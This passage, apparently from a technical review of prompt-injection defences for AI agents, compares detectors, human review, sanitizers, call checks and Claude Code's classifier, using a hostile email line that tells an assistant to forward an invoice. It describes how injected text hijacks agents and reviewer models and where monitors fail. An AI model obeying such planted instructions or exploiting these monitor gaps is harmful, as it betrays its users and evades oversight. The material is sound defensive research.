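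A reviewing model's results on one kind of material do not carry over easily to another. Haiku wrongly flagged 1.67% and 5% of the contracts in the two collections that Heimann and colleagues used. With different instructions, it wrongly flagged 67% of harmless HTML pages in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The strongest models in those tests also differed in their trade-off between missed attacks and false flags. The published accuracies imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks on HTML pages while flagging 14% of harmless ones, and that Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% while flagging 4%. Astra is the safer choice if a person checks its flags, but Opus 5.5 is safer if a flag blocks the result outright, because it flags fewer harmless pages.

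Adding more models does not necessarily improve detection. *CourtGuard* (2025) describes a classifier in which one model argues that a text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. It raised fewer false alarms than a single-model judge but was generally worse at detecting injections.

### Protecting the reviewer from the text

The reviewing model is open to injection for the same reason as the agent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys attacks that steer a model's verdict through the text it assesses, and Li and colleagues found that such text could also change the verdicts of systems built for safety decisions.

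The application can limit the damage from a hijacked reviewing model by giving it no functions. The model could still return a wrong verdict, but it couldn't send an email. The application should also accept only a fixed set of verdicts and log the model's written reason without passing it to the agent, because the reason could contain the attacker's instruction.

A more drastic option is to hide the text from the reviewer. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), several judges vote after seeing only the type of action, a risk score and the tool's identifier. Instructions in an email can't influence these judges directly because they never read it. But without the text, they also couldn't tell the bookkeeper from the attacker, and their risk score presumably comes from an earlier stage that did read it.

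### How well people review

A person will not obey an instruction meant for an assistant, but may approve it without reading it carefully. Most of the evidence comes from people approving programming agents' actions rather than judging tool results.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, however, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while its classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

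Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable. If the figures are right, the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* only partly explains why people miss dangerous commands. The testers missed about five in six even early in a session, before many prompts could have tired them.

Poor information probably explains some of the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work on users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that prompt users to allow or deny an action without giving any context. Software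 practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

For the office assistant, a useful review prompt would show the sender, the suspicious sentence and the user's original request. Such prompts would also have to be rare, because people have less attention for dangerous messages when harmless ones fill the review queue. Li and colleagues include this kind of flooding among an attacker's possible goals.

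### The CASCADE pipeline and its audit

The most detailed public account of how many cases reach a person is the 2026 audit of CASCADE by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş. They examined the recorded decision for every text in their test. As documented, CASCADE works in five steps:

1. Rules look for known attack patterns in the text.
2. An embedding model compares the text with 565 reference texts, some harmless and some malicious.
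3. A policy stage combines the results into one score. It refers the text for review at 0.36 and blocks it at 0.49.
4. Optionally, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads some of the referred texts. It can recommend blocking, keeping the referral or allowing.
5. An output guard searches responses for passwords, access keys and similar secrets.

Everything runs on local hardware, so an organisation could screen its email without sending it to another company. The test corpus contained 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were attacks and 1,521 were harmless.

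Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own system, CASCADE, on texts they had used while developing it, so none of their figures estimates how it would perform on new traffic. They also tested no outside detector for comparison. But they had full access to the code and published the individual records, and several of their findings contradict earlier versions of their paper. The first version presented the results of the rules alone as those of the whole system.

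The table gives the verdicts with and without Llama 3. The counts come from the audit's record of how verdicts changed between the two runs.

| Verdict | Without Llama 3: attacks | Harmless | With Llama 3: attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 182 | 1,343 | 182 | 1,343 |
| Review | 3,269 | 155 | 1,826 | 106 |
| Block | 28 | 23 | 1,471 | 72 |

Recall and the false-positive rate assume two outcomes, so both depend on how referrals are counted. Without Llama 3, the false-positive rate is 11.70% if referrals count as positives (178 of 1,521) and 1.51% if only blocks do (23 of 1,521). Recall changes even more, from 94.77% to 0.80%. No single way of counting gives both 94.77% recall and a 1.51% false-positive rate, so reporting only those two figures would wrongly suggest an excellent detector. The pipeline referred 68.5% of all texts to a person.

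### What the review model changed

The pipeline sent 1,628 texts, or 32.56% of the total, to Llama 3, which took about 2.5 seconds on each. As a result, 1,492 referrals became blocks, 1,443 of them attacks and 49 harmless. The human queue fell to 38.6% of texts, and the precision of the blocks rose from 54.90% to 95.33%.

Yet if referrals count as positives, recall and the false-positive rate did not change, because a text that moves from review to block counts as positive in both stages. Only a move from review to allow could have changed these figures, and none occurred. Llama 3's output suggested allowing 93 texts, but a condition in the policy stage kept them all in review.

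In 90 of those 93 cases, the model had classified the text as not malicious, correctly in 57 and wrongly in 33. Accepting these classifications would have reduced the false positives from 178 to 121 but raised the missed attacks from 182 to 215. Even if an attacker gets Llama 3 to classify an email as safe, the strict condition still sends it to the human queue, which improves security. However, people then have to read the 57 harmless texts.

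By the same counts, the model judged difficult harmless texts poorly. It gave a clear verdict on 106 of them and wrongly called 49 of those malicious (46%). It misjudged 2% of the attacks on which it gave a clear verdict.

Llama 3 sometimes gave identical texts different verdicts, even though Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The corpus contained 360 groups of identical texts in which every copy went to the model, and in 23 of those groups the copies received different verdicts. In CASCADE, an attacker gains little from this because neither verdict lets the text through. In a pipeline where the model can allow a text, an attacker could send the same text again and hope for a different verdict.

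### Wrappers that gave away the answer

About two thirds of the corpus (3,281 texts) had been placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a record of tool use. Four wrappers contained suspicious phrases of their own and appeared only around attacks, while the fifth was neutral and appeared only around harmless texts. A detector could therefore classify most of the corpus from the wrappers alone.

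Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested this with a rule that read only the opening characters. It caught 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, while a rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61.05%. They also compared CASCADE's verdicts on the same texts with and without their wrappers, counting referrals as flags. CASCADE flagged 21.15% of harmless texts without the wrapper and 3.21% with it. It flagged 86.00% of attacks without the wrapper and 97.99% with it.

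On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, recall was 85.84% and the false-positive rate was 21.13%, nearly twice the headline figure. Even this recall may be overstated, because nearly three quarters of the distinct reference texts used in step 2 also appeared in the corpus. CASCADE caught 92.41% of the unwrapped attacks that matched a reference text and 83.18% of the others.

Difficult wording did not cause all of the false alarms. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen texts that the pipeline flagged but the separate rule engine did not. Four were ordinary questions, including one about repairing a cracked pipe. Another was a request for harmful software that the corpus had mislabelled as harmless, so flagging it was correct.

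### Documented rules and executed rules

The records also showed that the pipeline had not run as documented.

The rule engine that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested alone was different from the one inside the pipeline. The separate engine flagged 6.05% of harmless texts, while the pipeline's engine flagged 52.66%. Comparing the separate engine with the full pipeline therefore can't show how much the embedding stage contributed. The documentation suggested that precise rules came first and the embedding stage caught what they missed, but in the test the later stages mainly removed the rules' false alarms.

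The blocking threshold led the pipeline to block 24 of the first 48 texts and none afterwards. A calibration component set the thresholds, and it behaved differently until it had processed a minimum number of requests, 50 by default. Twelve attacks that the pipeline blocked at the start reappeared verbatim later in the run, and the pipeline only referred them for review.

In the run without Llama 3, the output guard made the other 27 blocks. The corpus contained no responses for the guard to inspect, so the pipeline gave it the first 100 characters of each input. It reacted to words such as "password", and one of the texts it blocked asked how to reset a forgotten password. The guard caused all 23 wrong blocks, so the 1.51% false-positive rate comes from applying an output keyword filter to inputs and doesn't measure how well CASCADE detects injections.

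Even the review threshold was hard to establish. The released code contained four candidate values, and the deployment files set a value inconsistent with the records. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş inferred 0.36 from clusters that two adjustments had left in the recorded similarity scores. They couldn't check the blocking threshold this way because the pipeline had not recorded the combined score it used to make decisions.

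### What a pipeline's report has to include

An evaluation should report at least a table like the one above, showing how many attacks and harmless texts received each verdict. Readers can then calculate the rates under either way of counting and adapt them to their own traffic. Attacks made up 70% of the CASCADE corpus. If only 10 of every 10,000 tool results were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the pipeline without Llama 3 would refer about 1,030 of them to a person, or 10% instead of the 68.5% in the test. With Llama 3, it would block about 473 harmless results and 4 attacks, so less than 1% of the blocked results would be attacks, compared with 95.33% in the test.

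Few published evaluations allow this calculation. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six other defences for MCP and found a usable false-positive rate for only three. MCP-Guard's developers, for example, say that over 90% of traffic skips their arbitrating model but give no measured rate. The audit ends with a ten-item checklist, most of which concerns two questions:

- **Where did the test texts come from?** A report should separate original texts from derived ones, count duplicates and overlaps with the detector's own reference material, and include a baseline that reads only the wrappers.
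- **What ran?** A report should give the input each stage received, the thresholds and score behind each decision, the data used to choose those thresholds, and any effect of earlier requests on later ones.

The checklist does not include the accuracy of the human reviewers, which the audit did not measure. Without it, nobody can calculate the recall of the whole system:

recall = share of attacks blocked + share of attacks referred × reviewers' recall

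The 94.77% figure holds only if people recognise every attack they receive. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, CASCADE's recall would be about 14% without Llama 3 and 49% with it. These figures are only illustrative, since emails may be easier to judge than commands. But they show that the review model helps even though it leaves the 94.77% unchanged, because people no longer have to notice the attacks it blocks.

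## Blocking, warning about or rewriting a suspicious result

After a pipeline flags the sixth email, it still has to decide what the office assistant will read. The email contains the hostile line, but also delivery dates that the user wants. There are six main ways to handle it:

| Response | What the assistant reads | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | A short notice in place of the result | Everything in the result |
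| Warn | The whole email and a warning | Nothing, unless the assistant obeys the line anyway |
| Mark as data | The whole email, with symbols around or inside it | Some accuracy |
| Cut | The email without the suspected passage | Harmless text cut by mistake |
| Rewrite | A new version written by another model | Facts that the model drops or changes |
| Extract | Only certain values, such as the delivery dates | Anything that nobody thought to ask for |

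A pipeline needs a detector to find the problem before it can withhold a suspicious result, warn about it or cut text from it. It can also mark, rewrite or extract data from every result, which doesn't require a detector.

### Withholding the result

If a developer turns blocking on, Pydantic's add-on replaces a high-risk result with a notice that can give the function's name and the level of risk. The notice lets the assistant tell the user that the pipeline withheld something instead of, for example, reporting an empty inbox. Only the application, not the model, receives a summary of what the detector found.

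The add-on withholds the whole result if any part of it fails the check. If `read_email` returns six emails together and one fails, the user sees none of them. An application can avoid this by fetching the emails one at a time, or by checking each item separately, as Google does in Gemini.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how withholding suspicious results affects a whole agent. They gave GPT-4o a detector from ProtectAI that rejects such results. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 57.69% to 7.95%, but benign utility halved, from 83.02% to 41.49%. Utility under attack fell from 50.01% to 21.14%, so even during attacks the agent completed fewer user tasks than it did with no defence.

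The loss was worse on τ-bench, a benchmark of long conversational tasks, when data-stealing attacks were added to it. The detector stopped every attack but cut benign utility from 51.73% to 6.90%. False alarms that accumulate over a task could explain a fall this large. In Mozilla.ai's tests, a ProtectAI detector flagged about 25% of harmless prompts. If a task needs seven tool results, and the detector independently has a 25% chance of wrongly withholding each one, only 13% of tasks get all seven (0.75⁷). On τ-bench, the agent completed 13% as many tasks with the detector as without it. The number seven is invented, and the 25% comes from prompts rather than tool results, but the calculation shows how a mediocre false-positive rate can make an agent almost useless.

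### Adding a warning

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes suspicious results on with a warning. In its automatic mode, a detector that Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe works as follows:

1. Claude Code reads a file, fetches a web page, runs a command or calls an outside tool.
2. The probe, which runs on Anthropic's servers, scans the output before the agent reads it.
3. If the output looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context.
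4. The agent reads the warning together with the full output. The warning tells it to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

Claude Code also has a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions without reading tool results. Anthropic added the probe because the agent does read them, and a hijacked agent might propose an action that the classifier would approve. If a check finds something suspicious in what a helper agent did after it finishes a task, Claude Code likewise adds a warning to the helper's report rather than discarding it.

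The office assistant would receive the whole sixth email with a warning that part of it may be hostile. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets the delivery dates. A developer can therefore set a lower threshold for warnings than for blocks, and could warn the agent about some uncertain results that would otherwise go to a person.

A warning leaves the hostile line in the assistant's context, and the assistant can ignore the warning. Anthropic published error rates for the classifier that checks actions but not for the probe, so its figures don't show how often the probe finds an injection or how often the agent then heeds the warning. The closest evidence is the experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which a passage of reasoning about injections protected one model completely. But that passage was part of the model's own response, which may have a stronger effect than a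 warning beside the email.

### Marking text as data

Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's preventive measures, changes the form in which the model receives the email but keeps its content. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three modes: *delimiting* puts symbols before and after the text, *datamarking* replaces every space with a symbol, as in "Delivery^is^on^Tuesday", and *encoding* converts the text to an encoding such as Base64.

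Microsoft's random delimiters are harder to forge than fixed ones. The detectors should run before the marking, because a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may not work on datamarked or encoded text.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of marking that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Google found that the tokens worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to react to them. Summary quality was mostly preserved, but the method would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If Google's explanation is right, the model hasn't really learned to separate data from instructions. Marking may do less against the line in the sixth email, which has no typical trigger phrase to break up.

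According to *RAISED* (2026), AgentDojo's version of spotlighting uses simple delimiting, which wraps each tool result in « and » and adds one instruction about these symbols to the system prompt. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate only from 57.69% to 41.65%, and benign utility fell to 71.66%. Some of the lost utility may come from tasks such as paying a bill, which require the agent to follow a document when the added instruction forbids it. These results do not show how well datamarking or encoding would work.

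*Prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after every tool result, did better in the same test. The attack success rate was 27.82%, and benign utility was 85.53%, about the same as with no defence. Repeating the request lengthens the context but removes nothing from the email. On τ-bench, however, sandwiching and spotlighting both left the attack success rate at about 53%, compared with 56.09% for the undefended agent.

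### Cutting out the suspected passage

A later check may stop a hijacked assistant from sending the invoice, but *SPILLWAY* (2026) notes that the assistant can keep working for the attacker and neglect the user's task. Removing the hostile line before the assistant reads it avoids both problems.

*PISanitizer* (2025) sets three goals for this kind of removal: effectiveness (the injection is gone), utility (the text still serves the user's task) and efficiency. The model that cleans the text can differ from the agent's model. For example, a small open model such as Llama 3.1-8B could clean text for GPT-5.

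Methods differ in how they find the suspicious passage and how much they remove. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to classify each token and removes instructions addressed to AI systems, whether or not they are malicious. This suits the office assistant because the bookkeeper's request to forward an invoice is addressed to a person and should stay. The model was trained on ordinary requests to AI models, so it did not need artificial examples of attacks. Das and colleagues report that the method reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% with no loss of utility. It would still remove a legitimate instruction to an assistant, such as a supplier's note on how automated systems should confirm an order.

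*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also labels individual tokens and can delete the ones it classifies as injected. The detector always runs, but the developer decides whether to delete anything. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) works with whole sentences. It starts from one that looks like an injection and extends the deletion to suspicious sentences next to it. An attacker may spread an instruction over several sentences, so deleting only the most obvious one could leave the rest in place.

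*SPILLWAY* uses rules instead of a model to remove text that imitates system or user labels, and to replace passages that address the agent or dictate a function call with a placeholder. When a passage addresses the agent, the rule cuts everything from that point to the end of the tool result. In the sixth email, the delivery dates come before the hostile line and would survive. If the hostile email were the first of six in a single result, the cut would also remove the other five. Another rule looks for the template that a benchmark wraps around its injections, which will raise the system's score on that benchmark but won't protect against attackers who use different wording.

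*PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general-purpose language model without any extra training:

1. The application asks the model whether the text contains an injected instruction.
2. If the model finds one, the application asks it to copy out the injected text.
3. Ordinary software searches the original for the closest match and deletes it.

The search has to be approximate, or *fuzzy*, because a language model may alter a character or two when it copies the injection. Since software deletes the text, the model can't add anything to the email or reword the delivery dates. But if the model copies only half of the injection, the other half stays in the email. The PromptArmor paper reports an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, with a utility under attack of 68.68%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results and noted that PromptArmor used different instructions for each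 benchmark, which makes it harder to know how well it would work elsewhere.

### Rewriting with the Minimizer and Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites the data going into and out of each function. It consists of two "firewalls", both language models that follow fixed instructions. The *Minimizer* edits the arguments of a function call, and the *Sanitizer* edits the result:

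1. The agent proposes a function call.
2. The Minimizer reads the user's request, the function's description and the arguments. It removes any information that the function doesn't need.
3. The application runs the function with the edited arguments.
4. The Sanitizer reads the result and the user's request. It writes the result out again in the same format, without any instructions unrelated to the request.
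5. The agent reads the new version and either proposes another call or answers the user.

For the office assistant, the Sanitizer would remove only the hostile line from the six emails and return the rest. If that line got through and the assistant tried to send the invoice, the Minimizer would compare the call with the request for a summary and could remove the invoice from the message.

The table compares these firewalls with the other defences on AgentDojo, all with GPT-4o as the agent.

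| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Blocking detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Spotlighting | 71.66% | 55.64% | 41.65% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 85.53% | 67.25% | 27.82% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Both firewalls | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |

The Sanitizer has the best balance in this table, but it is unclear how much benign utility it loses. The detailed results in the same paper give its benign utility as 67.68%, which differs from the table, so the loss compared with no defence is either 9 or 15 points. Processing every result also takes time. Without attacks, the full set of tasks took 511 seconds with no defence, 1,697 with the Sanitizer and 2,384 with both firewalls.

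On τ-bench, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 56.09% to 0%, while benign utility rose from 51.73% to 59.09%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't explain why utility rose even though there were no injections to remove. Perhaps the rewritten results were easier for the agent to use.

Their claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks is too strong. On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 67.5% to 16.33%. They blame the benchmark, which adds the attacker's functions to the agent's selection and counts any call to one as a success. When they let the agent choose its own functions, the rate was 9.25% without a defence and 2.58% with the Sanitizer. On the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, the rate fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. They also conclude that the attacks in these benchmarks are too weak. When they tried stronger ones, more attacks got past both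 the Sanitizer and PromptArmor.

### Why adding the Minimizer did not help

The Sanitizer alone had already reduced the measured attack success rate to zero, so the Minimizer could not lower it further. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added the Minimizer, benign utility fell from 74.09% to 58.41%.

In one failure, the user wanted the best-rated hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels it had found. The Minimizer could not determine whether these hotels were suitable, so it replaced them with Le Meurice, the Ritz Paris, the Savoy and Claridge's. In another call, it replaced four real hotel names with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel". The Minimizer was supposed to remove private information, but it tried to solve the user's task with less information than the agent had.

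The application could prevent this kind of mistake by allowing the Minimizer only to delete arguments or parts of them, and checking in code that every remaining value appeared in the original call. The Minimizer could still delete something necessary.

Even when there is no attack, an honest agent may send a function more personal information than the function needs. The Minimizer can prevent this, but the benchmark's attack success rate doesn't count such disclosures. On its own, the Minimizer reduced that rate to 18.15%, mainly by stopping attacks that tried to steal data.

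### Extracting only the values that the task needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from the observation that functions often return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants a colleague's email address may also receive a phone number, a postal address and a comments field, and an injection can sit in any of the extra text. Their first module, *ParseData*, passes on only the necessary values:

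1. When the agent chooses a function, the application asks a language model which values it expects, in what format and within what limits. For a delivery date, the format might be year, month and day.
2. The application runs the function.
3. The language model reads the result and extracts those values. If it can't find one, it has to return "None" instead of making one up.
4. The agent receives the extracted values and never reads the original result.

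If the user had asked only for the delivery dates, the assistant would receive a list of dates without the line about the invoice. However, the language model applies the format itself, and hostile text could cause it to deviate from that format. A check in ordinary code, such as a date parser, would be more reliable because it would not follow instructions in the text.

ParseData works less well for summarizing emails because the assistant needs their whole text. Yu and colleagues therefore added *CheckTool*, which gives the tool result to a language model and checks whether the model responds by proposing a function call. If it doesn't, the agent gets the text. Otherwise, the application can reject the result, or tell the model which call the text triggered and have it remove the words responsible.

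They tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open models. The table gives the results for AgentDojo's standard attack, the strongest of the three attacks they tried.

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| | ParseData | 54.64% | 54.27% | 4.53% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.45% | 52.37% | 0.53% |
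| Llama-3.1-70b | None | 49.48% | 35.09% | 22.23% |
| | ParseData | 38.14% | 33.40% | 1.69% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.87% | 26.03% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32b | None | 83.51% | 65.96% | 29.82% |
| | ParseData | 63.92% | 58.80% | 2.00% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.36% | 47.42% | 0.11% |

The combination stopped nearly every attack, whereas spotlighting left attack success rates of 13% to 25% on the same models. But with both modules, utility under attack was lower than with no defence for all three models, so the table does not support Yu and colleagues' description of it as competitive. Without an attack, Qwen3-32b completed 81 of the 97 user tasks undefended and only 44 with both modules, not many more than the 36 with a blocking detector.

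CheckTool caused much of the damage to Qwen3-32b, whose benign utility was 42.27% with CheckTool alone. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed information that the task needed. The method carries this risk because harmless text can also suggest a function call. A model could easily propose `send_email` after reading the bookkeeper's request to forward the invoice, and CheckTool would then delete the request.

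Giving ParseData the full conversation as context raised Qwen3-32b's benign utility from 63.92% to 72.16% and lowered its attack success rate from 2.00% to 1.16%. But it lowered Llama-3.1-70b's benign utility from 38.14% to 25.77%, so a developer would have to test the setting on the model they use. For Qwen3-32b, ParseData with the full conversation looks like a better choice than both modules together, unless a successful attack would be extremely harmful.

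### Missing, altered and false facts

A model that rewrites an email or extracts values from it has to read the hostile text first, and it can copy the attacker's instruction into the clean version. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, the injection was in an unusual encoding. The Sanitizer identified the encoded text as dangerous and reported that it had removed it, but it had translated the instruction into plain English. The agent then made the hotel booking the attacker wanted. The pipeline should therefore keep treating rewritten text as untrusted.

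Rewriting can also remove what the user needs. In tests without attacks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer. They attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the Sanitizer. In one of those two, the user wanted to pay a harmless bill, which the Sanitizer flagged as unsafe. In the other, a function returned the user's own account number, which did not match the landlord's account in the request. The Sanitizer treated the mismatch as a possible attempt to redirect money and returned an empty result. These cases contradict the paper's figure of zero false positives, although the Sanitizer's instructions in the two examples differ from the standard ones and may belong to another version.

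If the Sanitizer drops a delivery date from the fifth email, the assistant's summary will not mention it, and the user may not notice. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors by comparing the dates, amounts and account numbers in the original and rewritten versions. The Sanitizer invented any value that appears only in the rewritten version, but a value it removed may have been part of the injection, so the application would have to show that value to the user or send it for review.

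None of these methods reliably corrects a false statement that contains no instruction. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds text that gives the attacker's address instead. ParseData extracts the attacker's address because it is the kind of value the agent asked for, in the right format. The agent then calls the function the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient. Yu and colleagues say their defence misses this attack, and that AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised function calls. The near-zero attack success rates on that benchmark therefore provide little evidence about attacks that supply false values.

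*SPILLWAY* addresses one common form of the problem by removing claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. This would stop a fraudulent notice in a supplier's email, but it would also remove a genuine one, and the assistant might then pay an account that the supplier has closed. The two notices can have identical wording, so the assistant has to check the account number against a source outside the email, for example by asking the user to call the supplier on a phone number they already have.

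## Checking the next function call before it runs

If every earlier stage misses the hostile line in the sixth email, the office assistant reads it but has not yet forwarded the invoice. To do so, it has to propose a `send_email` call, which the application can refuse to run. The application decides using a *call check*, which tests whether sending an email to an outside address follows from a request to summarise this week's supplier emails. The check would work just as well if the instruction had come from a poisoned function description or an image that no detector could read.

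An application can check the next function call by applying fixed rules, having a language model compare the call with the user's request, or running the agent again without the request to see whether it proposes the same call.

### Fixed rules on names and arguments

The simplest rules check only the function's name, allowing `read_email` but refusing `send_email`. More precise rules also check the arguments. For example, the application could let the assistant send email only to people who have written to the user before. This would stop the assistant from sending the invoice to a stranger's address. But if the attacker sent the sixth email from their own address, the assistant could still send the invoice there.

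A check at this point can also examine the function itself. Mattsson and colleagues built their classifier into a program that intercepts each MCP call and judges the description of the function the model has chosen. This check would miss the poisoned currency converter, because the converter itself never runs.

### Comparing the call with the user's goal

OpenAI Guardrails, a set of checks that developers can add to an agent, uses a language model to compare function calls with what the user wants. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. The agent proposes a weather lookup and a $1,000 transfer to an unknown recipient, and the check raises an alarm before either call runs. The check also examines what functions return and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

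The model outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1 that an action doesn't fit the user's goal. The check raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the developer sets, 0.7 in OpenAI's example. It should not flag related actions that help with the goal, even inefficiently. If the user asked for a summary, forwarding an invoice is clearly unrelated. But if the user asked the assistant to answer suppliers' questions, `send_email` is a related action, and the model has to detect that the recipient or attachment is wrong.

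OpenAI first tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned actions at a false-positive rate of 1%, and took about 1.5 seconds per check. In the published example, the user wants to schedule a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. A call this unrelated to the request is easy to catch, so the score is weak evidence that the check would catch attacks that use the same function as the user's task.

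A later version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports a different test, with 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the default model's recall was zero, and GPT-5's was 58%. The zero is less alarming than it looks because only 97 of the conversations were harmless, so a single false alarm exceeds 1%. The threshold therefore has to be above the score of every harmless conversation, and one harmless conversation with a very high score can reduce recall to nearly zero. The default model's precision at 95% recall was 99.86%, which implies about two false alarms among the 97, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 7%.

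The new test may also measure more than how well the check judges calls. Its 949 attacked AgentDojo conversations match the number of task pairs that Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted in the benchmark. If OpenAI included every pair, some of the positives are conversations in which the agent ignored the injection, and the score depends partly on how well the check finds injections in tool results.

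### Running the agent again without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next call depends mostly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent reads the tool results and proposes its next call as usual.
2. In a parallel *masked run*, the same model reads the same tool results without the user's request. A neutral prompt tells it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions it finds there.
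3. The application stores every call that the masked run proposes.
4. It compares the agent's call with all the stored calls, using embeddings, and stops the agent if the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.8.

If both runs of the office assistant propose an email to the same outside address, the idea must have come from the emails, not the user. For `send_email`, the application compares only the recipients, since the wording can vary between runs. It keeps the masked run's earlier calls for comparison because that run may carry out the attacker's task immediately, while the other run finishes part of the user's task first.

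Comparing the two runs also avoids some unnecessary interruptions. If the injection produces a call in the masked run but the agent ignores it, the calls don't match and the agent carries on.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate over four types of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. Benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%, and the cost of model calls roughly doubled. Against the strongest attack, the success rate fell from 51.03% to 0.95%, but utility under attack also fell, from 54.05% to 32.91%, because MELON ends the whole task when it detects an attack. Combining MELON with prompt sandwiching raised benign utility to 76.29%, with an average attack success rate of 0.32%.

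MELON wrongly flagged 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. The risk is real, but MELON cannot distinguish instructions the user told the agent to follow from instructions an attacker planted. MELON would probably also stop the office assistant if the user asked the assistant to do whatever the supplier needs.

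Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt, that averages the similarity scores. If μ is the expected score for a harmless call and θ is the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

A matching formula gives an upper bound on the miss rate. With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03% (the paper gives 0.018%). But the bound requires the runs to err independently, and here the same model would read the same text 100 times. The check would also add 100 model calls to every step.

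### What the checker reads

A checker that reads the six emails is vulnerable to injection, as the reviewing models are, so Anthropic gives Claude Code's action classifier only the user's messages and the agent's calls, without any tool results. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that, for example, the user has implicitly approved an action.

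Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions to send a project's secret settings to a web address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can block the call because the user didn't ask to send secrets anywhere. Some hostile text can still reach the classifier if a hijacked agent copies it into a call's arguments.

Without tool results, the checker also loses useful context. If the user asks the office assistant to answer a supplier's question, the checker receives a `send_email` call to an address the user never typed. It can't determine whether the assistant took the address from the supplier's email or the hostile line, or made it up. Anthropic accepts a similar loss in Claude Code, where the classifier can't trace a job number the user never mentioned.

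Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs on a set of *overeager* actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised. The classifier did worse when it also read the tool results and the agent's explanations. When it read only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier is part of auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

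1. Functions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
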